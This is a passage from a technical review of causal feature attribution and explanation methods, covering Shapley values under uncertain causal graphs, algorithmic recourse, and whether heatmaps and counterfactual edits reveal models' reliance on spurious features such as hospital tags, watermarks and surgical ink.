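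Methods that use the graph only to restrict the order of the features can be insensitive to some errors in it. Deleting the arrow from A to C changes nothing if arrows from A to B and from B to C still put A before C. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) tests such a method on a graph with 12 features and 26 arrows, and lists only 12 single-arrow deletions as having an effect. It also notes that complete insensitivity would be undesirable, since an explanation that uses causal order should change when the order does.

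### Effects under every equivalent graph

An analyst can estimate the effect under every graph that fits the data instead of choosing one. *Estimating high-dimensional intervention effects from observational data* (2008) introduced a method for this called IDA ("intervention calculus when the DAG is absent"), where a DAG is a causal graph without cycles. IDA uses the PC algorithm to find a group of Markov equivalent graphs. For each graph, it estimates the effect of X on Y by adjusting for X's direct causes in that graph. The result is a list of possible effects, and the smallest absolute value on the list is a lower bound on the size of the true effect.

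The possible effects can vary widely. *Minimal enumeration of all possible total effects in a Markov equivalence class* (2020) gives an example in which they are 3, 2, 1.8 and 0, so the effect cannot be negative but may be zero.

Even the sign of a feature's effect may depend on the graph. Suppose the model in the 0.8 example were f = x₂ − 0.3x₁. If x₁ causes x₂, raising x₁ by 1 changes the expected prediction by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If x₂ causes x₁, the change is −0.3. The causal Shapley value of x₁ also changes sign, from 0.1 under the first graph to −0.18 under the second. In this example x₂ ranks above x₁ under both graphs, with values of 0.6 and 0.88.

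A conclusion that A does not affect B can be safer. If none of the equivalent graphs has a chain of arrows from A to B, A does not affect B, whichever graph is true. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) uses this to build predictors from features that a sensitive attribute, such as sex, cannot affect. The conclusion still fails if the PC algorithm has missed a link, because the true graph is then not among the equivalent graphs.

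IDA is fast because it needs only the possible sets of direct causes of X, not a list of every graph, as *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015) explains. Shapley values, however, require the effects of setting several features at once. *Estimating the effect of joint interventions from observational data* (2014) shows that IDA's shortcut does not carry over to this case, because a set of causes that is possible for one feature may be incompatible with a set that is possible for another.

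For the same reason, an analyst should report each graph's attributions as a set. In the 0.8 example without hidden confounders, the attributions to x₁ and x₂ are either 0.4 and 0.6 or 0 and 1, depending on the graph. Separate ranges of 0 to 0.4 for x₁ and 0.6 to 1 for x₂ would wrongly suggest that x₁ could have 0.4 while x₂ has 1.

With limited data, the group of equivalent graphs may itself be wrong. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) addresses this in audits of whether a decision would have changed if a person's sensitive attribute had been different. It repeats causal discovery on random resamples of the data, lists the equivalent graphs each time, and reports how much the audit's result varies. The same procedure could give attributions a margin of error. But a hidden confounder would bias the graphs in every resample, so results that agree closely can still be wrong.

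### Treating a learned graph as the true one

*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the PC algorithm and IDA to compute attributions without asking experts for a graph. When IDA returns several possible effects for an arrow, the method uses their mean. In the 0.8 example, the mean of 0.8 and 0 would be 0.4, which is wrong under both graphs.

The method multiplies the effects along each path from a feature to the target, then adds up these products to get the feature's total effect, Wᵢ. It computes causal Shapley values with the learned graph and multiplies each by |Wᵢ| / Σ|Wⱼ|. Finally, it rescales the results so that they add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

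This weighting can distort the explanation even when the graph is right. Suppose the outcome's true average is 2x₁ + x₂ and the model matches it exactly. The features are independent with an average of 0, and x₁ = x₂ = 1, so x₁ contributes 2 and x₂ contributes 1. Causal SHAP multiplies these contributions by 2/3 and 1/3, then rescales them to 2.4 and 0.6. This counts causal strength twice and gives x₁ four times as much credit as x₂ instead of twice as much.

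Causal SHAP also gives zero to any feature that has no path to the target in the learned graph. In one of Ng and colleagues' simulations, smoking and stress both raise coffee drinking and the risk of lung cancer, but coffee has no effect on the risk. Causal SHAP gave coffee 0, while a standard version of SHAP gave it 1.95. But if the learned graph missed a single arrow, a real cause could also get zero. The simulations could not reveal this problem because the PC algorithm recovered both test graphs correctly. Colliders also determined the direction of every arrow in both graphs, so IDA had no alternatives to average.

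The results on real data are weak evidence. Ng and colleagues added features in order of importance and measured how well a random forest could then separate patients from healthy people. On irritable bowel syndrome data, their method averaged 0.8594, compared with 0.8589 for conditional Shapley values. On colorectal cancer data, it averaged 0.6271, compared with 0.6263 for the next-best method. The standard deviations across five runs were about 0.02, far larger than these differences. Any feature that predicts well also scores well on this test, whether or not it is a cause. Ng and colleagues leave hidden variables and uncertainty about the graph to future work.

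### Using only the direct causes of the output

An analyst can avoid most of the graph by measuring only direct effects. Li, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*, do this for models with yes-or-no features. The explanatory causal effect of a feature is the change in the probability of a positive prediction when someone switches that feature and holds all the others fixed:

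P(Ŷ = 1 | do(Xᵢ = 1), do(others)) − P(Ŷ = 1 | do(Xᵢ = 0), do(others))

A prediction does not cause any of the features, so every feature with a direct link to it must be a direct cause. The method finds these features with independence tests. It then compares the predictions for records that differ on one direct cause and agree on the rest. The result does not depend on the direction of the arrows among the features. Finding the direct causes of one variable is feasible even with thousands of features.

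The drawback is that the method leaves out indirect effects. In the 0.8 example, x₁ gets zero in every row of the table, including the first, where changing x₁ has a large effect on the expected prediction. The method also assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the data are faithful to the graph. Faithfulness fails for a pure interaction, such as the earlier example Y = X₁ × X₂. To catch such cases, the method also tests common combinations of features that have no link to the prediction.

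The method is most useful to someone who has only a record of past predictions, because anyone who can run the model can measure direct effects by changing its inputs.

### Putting a limit on hidden confounding

Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, note that observational data alone cannot test whether unobserved confounders exist. But an analyst can run a sensitivity analysis by assuming a limit on the confounders' influence and calculating how much the explanation could change.

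Suppose experts are sure that x₂ does not cause x₁ in the 0.8 example. If hidden confounding contributes c to the correlation, the arrow from x₁ accounts for the remaining 0.8 − c, and the causal Shapley value of x₁ is (0.8 − c)/2. If the experts also judge that c is between −0.3 and 0.3, this value is between 0.25 and 0.55. It is positive across the whole range, but x₁ ranks above x₂ only when c is below −0.2, so the ranking is uncertain.

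Without such a limit, even the sign of the effect is uncertain, because the same data would fit an effect of −0.2 if confounding contributed 1. The limit has to come from knowledge of the subject, and every pair of features might need one.

### Advice when the causal model is uncertain

Algorithmic recourse is advice for people who want a different decision, and errors in the causal model can make it useless. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) proved that if an action affects other features, no one can in general guarantee its success without knowledge of the true structural equations, which no amount or type of data can replace.

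Even a randomized experiment may not show how a change would affect a particular person. Suppose half of all applicants have savings, whether or not they take a budgeting course. The course may have no effect on anyone, or it may reverse the result for everyone, so that people who would have saved do not and the others do. In both cases, an experiment would find savings among half of those who took the course and half of those who did not. But an applicant who has no savings and has not taken the course would benefit from it only in the second case.

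Karimi and colleagues therefore look for actions that will probably work. They assume a known graph and no hidden confounders, so only the equations are uncertain. One of their methods averages over many possible equations and requires the expected score after the action to exceed the approval threshold by a multiple of the score's standard deviation. Another uses the average effect of the action on similar people.

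Tests of these methods used simulated loan applications with seven features. When the lender's model was a logistic regression, advice based on a single set of fitted linear equations worked only 19 percent of the time, even though the graph was correct. A more flexible fit raised this to 41 percent. The smallest change that works under a fitted model only just reaches the threshold, so a small error in the equations can make it fail. The method with a safety margin worked every time, and its recommended changes were only about a sixth larger.

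*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) also allows the graph to be uncertain. In its example, the data cannot show whether a mortgage applicant's savings reduce their debt or their debt prevents them from saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under both.

They compared three ways of choosing an action for 1,000 rejected applicants in simulations with 3 and 20 features.

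| Requirement for the action | 3 features: received advice | 3 features: advice worked | 20 features: received advice | 20 features: advice worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works under one randomly chosen graph | 945 | 557 | 433 | 181 |
| Works under every equivalent graph | 906 | 896 | 341 | 251 |
| Works under 80 percent of the graphs | 925 | 882 | 436 | 184 |

With 20 features, advice that had to work under every graph still failed about a quarter of the time. The true graph was among those considered, but Li and colleagues had to estimate its equations from only 128 records. The 80 percent rule did hardly better than choosing a graph at random, because it allows an action to fail under 4 of the 20 graphs, and the true graph may be one of those 4.

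Requiring success under every graph can also leave people without advice. If an applicant can change only x₁ and the model uses only x₂, no action works under a graph in which x₂ causes x₁. One loan simulation had eight possible graphs, and applicants could not change their savings directly. Requiring success under all eight graphs produced advice for only 19 of 1,000 people, and the advice worked for 17 of them. Requiring success under half of the graphs produced advice for 202 people, and it worked for 186.

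Giving some graphs more weight than others helps only if the weights are good. In a test with 500 applicants and 20 features, equal weights produced advice for 205 people, and it worked for 162. Li and colleagues then put 80 percent of the weight on a wrong graph, chosen for being too optimistic. This produced advice for 258 people, but it worked for only 38.

They recommend telling people under which graphs an action would fail. For example, a mortgage applicant could learn that paying off debt will be enough only if the debt is what keeps them from saving.

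## Whether attributions reveal reliance on a spurious feature

An auditor who only wants to know whether a model relies on a spurious feature, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray, needs less causal knowledge than an applicant who wants advice. Many people use attributions for such audits, and some well-known successes have encouraged them. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image classifier recognized wolves by the snow behind them. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues produced heatmaps (attributions drawn over the pixels of an image) that highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses.

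These cases show that attributions can point to a spurious feature, but not how often attributions miss one or highlight a feature that the model ignores.

### One attribution, opposite models

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that many attribution methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, cannot reliably show whether a model responds to changes in a feature. In the worst case, they do no better than guessing. The theorem applies to any method that meets two conditions:

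- **Completeness.** As with the efficiency axiom for Shapley values, the attributions add up to the prediction minus its average over a baseline, such as the training data or a single black image.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. (This differs slightly from the Shapley axiom of the same name.)

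For such a sum, the two conditions leave only one possible attribution for feature j:

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

The average on the right depends on the model's behavior across the whole baseline, including at values far from the case being explained. Suppose four models predict the percentage risk of a disease from the brightness of a mark on an X-ray. The mark has five equally common brightness levels, and the image being explained has level 3.

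| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Attribution at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 0 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 20 |

Models A, B and C get the same attribution, but a slightly brighter mark leaves the risk unchanged in A, raises it in B and lowers it in C. Model D gets a large attribution, although small changes in brightness do not affect its output.

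The proof generalizes this example. We can choose any behavior near the case, then adjust the function elsewhere until the attribution takes any value we like. The same attribution therefore fits a model that responds to the feature and one that does not. Suppose a user who sees this attribution concludes with probability p that the model responds. The user is then right with probability p about the first model and 1 − p about the second. If sensitivity is the chance of recognizing a model that responds, and specificity the chance of recognizing one that does not, then in the worst case

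sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin flip does equally well.

The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to include the adjusted functions. Neural networks of moderate size qualify, but linear models do not. The theorem covers changes to one feature or group of features within a limited range, with the others fixed, and the baseline must include values outside that range. It therefore does not cover a single yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tag is present. If the model is a sum of separate functions and a share q of the baseline cases have the tag, the attribution for a tagged case is (1 − q) · [f(1) − f(0)], which is zero only if the tag makes no difference. In other models, interactions with other features can still cancel out the tag's effect on the attribution. For an image classifier, however, a tag is a pattern of many pixels, each with many possible values.

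Training might also rarely produce models like B and C. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues studied the simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the attribution at x = 1 had the wrong sign for the direction of the model's response in 25 to 50 percent of the models. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, and used attributions to predict how the output would change when one feature moved by up to 10 percent of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Methods that use only the model's behavior near the case, such as the gradient (the sensitivity of the output to a tiny change in each input), sometimes did much better on tables of data. Every method was close to guessing on images, but these tests treated single pixels as features, so they are weak evidence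 about whether a heatmap can reveal a whole tag.

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to query the model directly. The user tries n random values of the feature within a range δ and concludes that the model responds if the output changes enough for any of them. A model that ignores the feature never causes a false alarm. If the output can change at most L times as fast as the feature, the chance of detecting a response of size ε is

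sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a sensitivity of 92 percent. For ten pixels that may all change at once, a sensitivity above 90 percent takes about 20,000 queries, because the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Only someone who already suspects a particular tag can avoid most of these queries by adding or removing the tag.

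### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help users who do not know which spurious feature to look for. They trained neural networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognize dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

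To confirm that a network relied on the planted signal, the researchers added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the signal if more than 85 percent of these images switched to the planted class, and as normal if fewer than 10 percent did.

They tested three kinds of explanation:

- Four attribution methods produced heatmaps: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (another variant of the gradient).
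- TCAV measures how sensitive the score for a class is to a concept, which the user defines by supplying example images.
- Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a particular prediction.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmap for each image containing the planted signal with an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the signal. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag but only 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur. The heatmaps could therefore confirm reliance on a visible tag that the user already suspected, but they were poor at revealing the blur.

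They also highlighted the tag for normal networks. The table gives the similarity to the ideal heatmap for two of the tasks.

| Method | Bone age: network relies on tag | Bone age: normal network | Dogs: network relies on tag | Dogs: normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
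| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dogs, the gradient highlighted the tag slightly more when the network did not rely on it. A user who saw only one of these heatmaps could hardly tell whether the network relied on the tag.

Someone who does not know about the tag may inspect only images without it, and a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that is not there. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two kinds of network on such images and concluded that the heatmaps gave no clear warning. Their results for the tag are less clear-cut, because the two networks' heatmaps did differ, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods. This difference is hard to interpret without knowing how much the heatmaps of two normal networks differ, and a user with one network has nothing to compare it with.

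TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when the testers supplied them as concepts. It was also less prone to false alarms. When they tested only concepts that a radiologist would use, such as the wrist and finger joints, the faulty networks looked normal. Influence functions worked even for the blur, in that they returned more of the blurred training images when the test image was blurred. The user still had to choose a blurred image to test.

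Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The experimenters warned one group about possible spurious signals. These are the median ratings for classifiers that relied on such a signal.

| Explanation | Without warning | With warning |
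|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV tended to reject the faulty classifiers. Even without a warning, the explanations still lowered the median rating of these classifiers from 4 to 3. Unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations gave normal classifiers a median of 4, so they could tell the two kinds apart to some extent. But a middling rating would probably not stop people from using a faulty model.

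### Why heatmaps highlight a watermark

Clark and colleagues investigated why such false alarms happen. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same pictures. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks.

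The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUC, the probability that a random dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture, was 0.92 when the watermark was informative and 0.79 when it was equally common in dog and cat pictures.

The importance that the heatmaps gave the watermarked area barely depended on whether the network had trained on informative or uninformative watermarks. All five attribution methods gave the area about twice the average importance if the test image contained the watermark, and about average importance if it did not. The presence of the watermark explained 42 to 72 percent of the variation in the area's importance, depending on the method and on which networks were compared. Whether the training watermarks were informative explained only 2 to 3 percent.

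The heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network. Clark and colleagues also reversed the color encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures stayed the same, but for most methods the watermark now usually lowered the importance of the area. They conclude that the heatmaps mainly reflect how much a part of the image stands out.

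The heatmaps assigned the watermark the most importance in the networks trained without watermarks. This may be correct, because the watermark did affect those networks' output. Their AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images had it. A network trained on uninformative watermarks may also use the watermark as a suppressor variable, to correct the pixels beneath it. In both cases, a heatmap could correctly show that the watermark affects the output and still mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the network treats the watermark as a sign of a dog.

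The heatmaps also failed to reveal reliance on the watermark's absence. For a network trained on informative watermarks, a missing watermark suggests a cat as strongly as a watermark suggests a dog, but in pictures without a watermark, the area where it would appear got only average importance.

The study used one type of network and the default settings of each method, so other combinations might do better. All five methods gave the watermark slightly more importance when it was informative, but the difference was far too small to see in a single heatmap. A second experiment varied the lightness of whole images. One method, deconvolution, assigned more importance to lightness in unusually light or dark images only if lightness had been informative in training, as an auditor would want. The scores from the other four methods mostly followed the brightness of the test image.

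### Tests in which explanations succeeded

Comparing networks can remove much of the effect of parts that stand out in any image. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognize blond hair, using 10,000 pictures in which almost all the women were blond and almost none of the men were. They trained a second network on balanced data and a third to recognize gender. They averaged each network's heatmaps over many pictures and ranked the regions of the image by importance.

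If the first network relies on gender, its ranking should correlate with the gender network's even after accounting for the balanced network's. This remaining correlation was 0.85 to 0.97 for the faces and 0.76 to 0.92 in a similar test with chest X-rays, where the shortcut was the patient's sex. As Achara and colleagues added more counterexamples to the training data, the correlation fell toward zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces.

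This is good evidence that heatmaps contain information about shortcuts, including ones that people cannot easily see. But the auditor must already suspect a gender shortcut, have gender labels and train two more networks. With the labels alone, the auditor could compare the first network's accuracy across groups, and that comparison also revealed the problem. The heatmaps add information about which parts of the image the network uses.

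*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) describes a method for detecting shortcuts without the user having to name them. It examines classifiers that receive both an image and a text, and flags predictions that depend unusually heavily on one of them. In one test, the experimenters planted a hospital token in chest X-rays. The text mattered more than the image in 71.7 percent of cases without the token, but the image mattered more in 77.7 percent of cases with it. Across all the tests, the method flagged every planted image shortcut and 73.8 percent of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. With a looser threshold, it found 81 percent of the text shortcuts but raised false alarms for 4.4 percent of clean cases in one dataset and 6.7 percent in the other.

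These results are encouraging, but each test group had at most 15 cases. The method also needs reference cases to establish what is usual. If they all contained the hospital token, relying on it would look normal.

Another method succeeded in *Hide and Seek* (2026), which planted a shortcut at rates from 0 to 100 percent. The method's attributions to real concepts fell along with the network's accuracy on clean images, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. None of three variants of a rival method tracked the change consistently. An auditor with only one network would still need to know how large the attributions should be.

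Summaries over many images can also help, because a single heatmap may not show a shortcut that the model uses only occasionally. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) reports that combining heatmaps revealed shortcuts present in only a small fraction of images. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a chest X-ray model that was designed to be interpretable and produces a summary image for each disease. After the experimenters planted the text "CXR-ROOM1" on X-rays of enlarged hearts, the text was clearly legible in the summary for that disease. Like the hospital tag, the text was a visible mark that anyone would recognize as irrelevant.

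*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) points out that a heatmap concentrated on a lesion does not establish that the model relies on the lesion. In the brain-tumor dataset it examines, models can predict tumor type from parts of the image outside the tumor. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested methods of training a model with guidance on what its explanations should highlight. The methods that most improved the model's behavior were not necessarily the ones that most improved how plausible its explanations looked.

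### Chest X-rays and hospital marks

Concern about shortcuts in medical imaging grew after Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested pneumonia detectors across hospitals using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. A detector trained on data from two of the systems had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two, but 0.815 on X-rays from the third.

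Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of X-rays at one of the two training hospitals and 1.2 percent at the other. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. To test whether the detectors relied on this difference, Zech and colleagues built training sets that varied only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 at the third. When almost all the pneumonia cases came from one hospital, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 at the third.

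Heatmaps played a smaller part than later accounts suggest. The well-known heatmaps of the metal token came from a separate network that Zech and colleagues had trained to recognize the hospital, which it did almost perfectly. They show that the token identifies the hospital, but they don't show that the pneumonia detector used it. The network didn't need the token either, because most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. The researchers noticed only later, by looking through the images, that the emergency department's scanners stored X-rays with inverted colors and distinctive text.

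Explanations contributed more in a study of COVID-19 detectors. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of model that several recent papers had reported as highly accurate. The training data combined X-rays of COVID-19 patients from publications and websites with X-rays of other patients from a single hospital, so the models could use any difference between the sources to tell the two groups apart. The models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a similar failure and attributed it to differences in factors such as the X-ray machine and the patient's position.

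DeGrave and colleagues then used heatmaps to look for the cause. The heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. To test whether the markers affected the predictions, the researchers swapped them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. This divided the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the first image and multiplied them by about a million for the second. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

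They chose their heatmap method, an extension of integrated gradients, partly because of a guarantee that it highlights important pixels and not unimportant ones. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is consistent with a guarantee that a pixel the model never uses gets no credit. But it means the heatmap cannot reliably show how the output would respond to a change in this particular image, which the swap measured directly.

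Some later work also starts with a suspected shortcut and then tests it. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) uses explanations to identify possible shortcuts. In one experiment, it adds purple dots, like the marks dermatologists draw on skin, to synthetic images and measures the change in the predicted probability of cancer. *Auditing Sybil* (2026) examines Sybil, a model that predicts lung cancer risk from CT scans. The paper computes attributions from edited scans and finds that Sybil responds to chest electrodes and to what look like metal snaps on a hospital gown.

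Testing a model at other hospitals can miss a shortcut that works everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model that detects the tube could do well at every hospital and still miss patients who have not yet been treated, who most need a diagnosis. The best argument for using both heatmaps and external tests is that a heatmap highlighting the tube could reveal a problem that the tests miss.

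Someone still has to recognize the tube as a problem. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) notes that the COVID-19 heatmaps highlighted side markers and lung opacity in the same way. Radiologists could tell which was spurious because they knew how the images had been collected and what the disease looks like. When a shortcut is less obvious, a decisive test requires patients who have either the shortcut or the disease but not both, such as patients with a collapsed lung and no tube.

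### What would vindicate attributions as detectors

The theorem, the planted-signal experiments and the X-ray studies all indicate that an attribution alone does not establish whether a model relies on a spurious feature. Their results differ on how useful attributions are for finding features that might be spurious. The theorem concerns the worst case and changes within a limited range, so it does not rule out that a heatmap will usually reveal a large, visible mark. Heatmaps did reveal such marks in the experiments and hospitals, but users had to recognize the marks as irrelevant and confirm that they affected the output.

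A convincing test would give auditors a large set of models, some with planted shortcuts and some without, but not tell them what the shortcuts were or how many models had one. Some shortcuts should be hard to see. The models without shortcuts should be trained on images in which the same visual features appear equally often in every class, so that a method could not succeed by highlighting whatever stands out. Attributions would pass if auditors who used them found more shortcuts, at the same false-alarm rate, than auditors who had only the images, an edge-detection filter and the models' accuracy on different groups of cases.

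The same method should then find an unsuspected shortcut in a medical model before anyone tests the model at other hospitals, and correctly predict at which ones the model will fail.

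## Whether experiments on the model can replace the graph

DeGrave and colleagues showed without a causal graph that side markers affected their COVID-19 detectors, by swapping the markers between two X-rays and running the detectors again. Analysts can't rerun a patient or an economy this way, but they can rerun a model, so they may not need a graph to explain its decisions. How far experiments can replace the graph depends on whether an analyst can change one thing at a time and whether the question is about the model or the world.

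### The same mole with and without ink

Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before surgery. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether the ink affects a melanoma detector, a neural network sold in Europe as an approved medical device. The researchers photographed 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, with and without ink. They also cropped the images to remove the ink.

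| Images | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Benign moles flagged (of 107) |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| Cropped to remove the ink | 23 | 3 |

In ordinary records, marked moles probably differ from unmarked ones in many ways, since doctors mark the ones that worry them. In this experiment, the marked and unmarked moles were the same ones, so the disease cannot explain the 41 extra false alarms. The experiment does not show how the detector came to respond to ink. The study suggests that many of the melanomas among the detector's more than 120,000 training images had markings, but confirming this would require looking at those images.

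The cropped images isolate the effect of the ink less well. If cropping had removed only the ink, the detector should have flagged about 17 benign moles, as it did in the images without ink. It flagged 3, so cropping must have changed something else that affects the detector's output, perhaps the amount of surrounding skin.

### Edits that change several features

Most high-level features are harder to change on their own. To change the hair color in a photograph, an analyst needs an image generator, which may also change features that usually accompany that color. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is correlated with being female and wearing heavy makeup. A classifier trained on these photographs may rely on all three features. Some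 generators move an image straight toward the classifier's other answer, so a single edit may change hair, gender and makeup together. If the answer flips, the analyst can't tell which change caused it.

Bender and colleagues try to change one feature at a time. A large pretrained image model first converts the picture into a list of numbers, z. A "dictionary" supplies directions in the space of such lists, and ideally each direction vₖ corresponds to one feature. The method computes

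z′ = z + δ · vₖ

where δ is the size of the edit, and turns z′ back into a picture. It then runs the classifier on the new picture and checks that the intended feature has changed.

They used this method to look for shortcuts in a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. Only four of the dictionary's 6,144 directions produced verified flips, and one of those four corresponded to rail tracks, a shortcut that nobody had reported before. In a similar test with fireboats, the researchers calculated that one direction would flip the answer for 309 images, but verification with generated pictures confirmed only four of those flips.

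Many of the track edits still recomposed the whole scene instead of adding rails, and some left no train car in the picture. A person also had to compare the pictures before and after each edit to decide which directions were spurious. The classifier's output cannot show this, because it also flips when an edit changes a legitimate feature.

Text edits raise a similar difficulty, since changing a patient's gender in a text also requires changing words. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time. When they reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed its answer 14.1 percent of the time. Most of the apparent effect of gender may therefore be a general sensitivity to wording.

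Yang and colleagues then repeated part of a published study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. They compared the effect of each edit with that of a paraphrase that changed about as much of the text. The edit had a significantly larger effect in only 5 of 120 tests, all of which involved more colorful language and the smaller of two models.

This does not show that gender has no effect. The study had only 100 cases, and a paraphrase that slightly alters the meaning makes the comparison too strict. Flip rates can also be similar when rewording pushes answers either way but changing the gender pushes them consistently one way. Yang and colleagues found a consistent effect of this kind when they asked a model whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Changing the person to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which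 was too small to change many answers but clearly distinguishable from the effect of a paraphrase. In the melanoma study, the equivalent check would be a second photograph of each mole without ink.

*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) checks the edited text for side effects. In its example, a language model rewrites a sentence about a papaya to change the fruit's softness but not its color. The method accepts the new sentence only if the softness has changed and few other features have. This check covers only the features on the analyst's list, so an unlisted feature can change unnoticed. The method then uses the accepted texts to infer a causal graph of the features and the prediction, so its experiments help build the graph rather than replace it.

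### Explanations compared with edited texts

If edits reveal how a model responds to a feature, they can also test explanation methods. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB*, the first large collection of edited texts for this purpose. They started with 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked crowd workers to change what a review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise and leave the rest alone. This produced 15,089 texts in all. The actual effect of an edit is the difference between the model's outputs for the two versions, and an explanation method has to predict that difference from the original review.

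Other workers rated the texts from one to five stars, so CEBaB also separates effects on the prediction from effects on the label. Changing the food from bad to good raised the human rating by an average of 1.84 stars and the rating predicted by BERT, an older language model, by 1.90. For service, the figures were 0.98 and 1.42, so service affected BERT's predictions more than it affected the human ratings.

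Most of the explanation methods did worse than a simple baseline. To predict how the model's output would change if the food in a review became bad, the baseline finds another real review with bad food and the same values for the other three aspects, then compares the model's outputs for the two reviews. This is a form of matching, which researchers use to estimate effects when they cannot run an experiment.

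CEBaB relies on human editors to imagine how a review would have read if one thing had been different. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) replaced the editors' judgment with three causal models of their own, which describe nurses at risk of workplace violence, patients with various symptoms, and job applicants. The language model GPT-4o turns each set of feature values into a text. To create an edited version, the researchers set one feature, use the causal model's equations to update the features it affects, keep all random influences the same, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

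Toker and colleagues used these texts to compare explanation methods on five models. An error of 0 is perfect. The last column shows how often each method correctly judged which of two changes had the larger effect. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Method | Average error | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Match texts using a network trained on the same task | 0.34 | 74% |
| Match texts on predicted feature values, as in the CEBaB baseline | 0.45 | 69% |
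| Ask a language model to edit the text | 0.55 | 49% |
| Erase the feature inside the model (symptom data only) | 0.65 | 46% |

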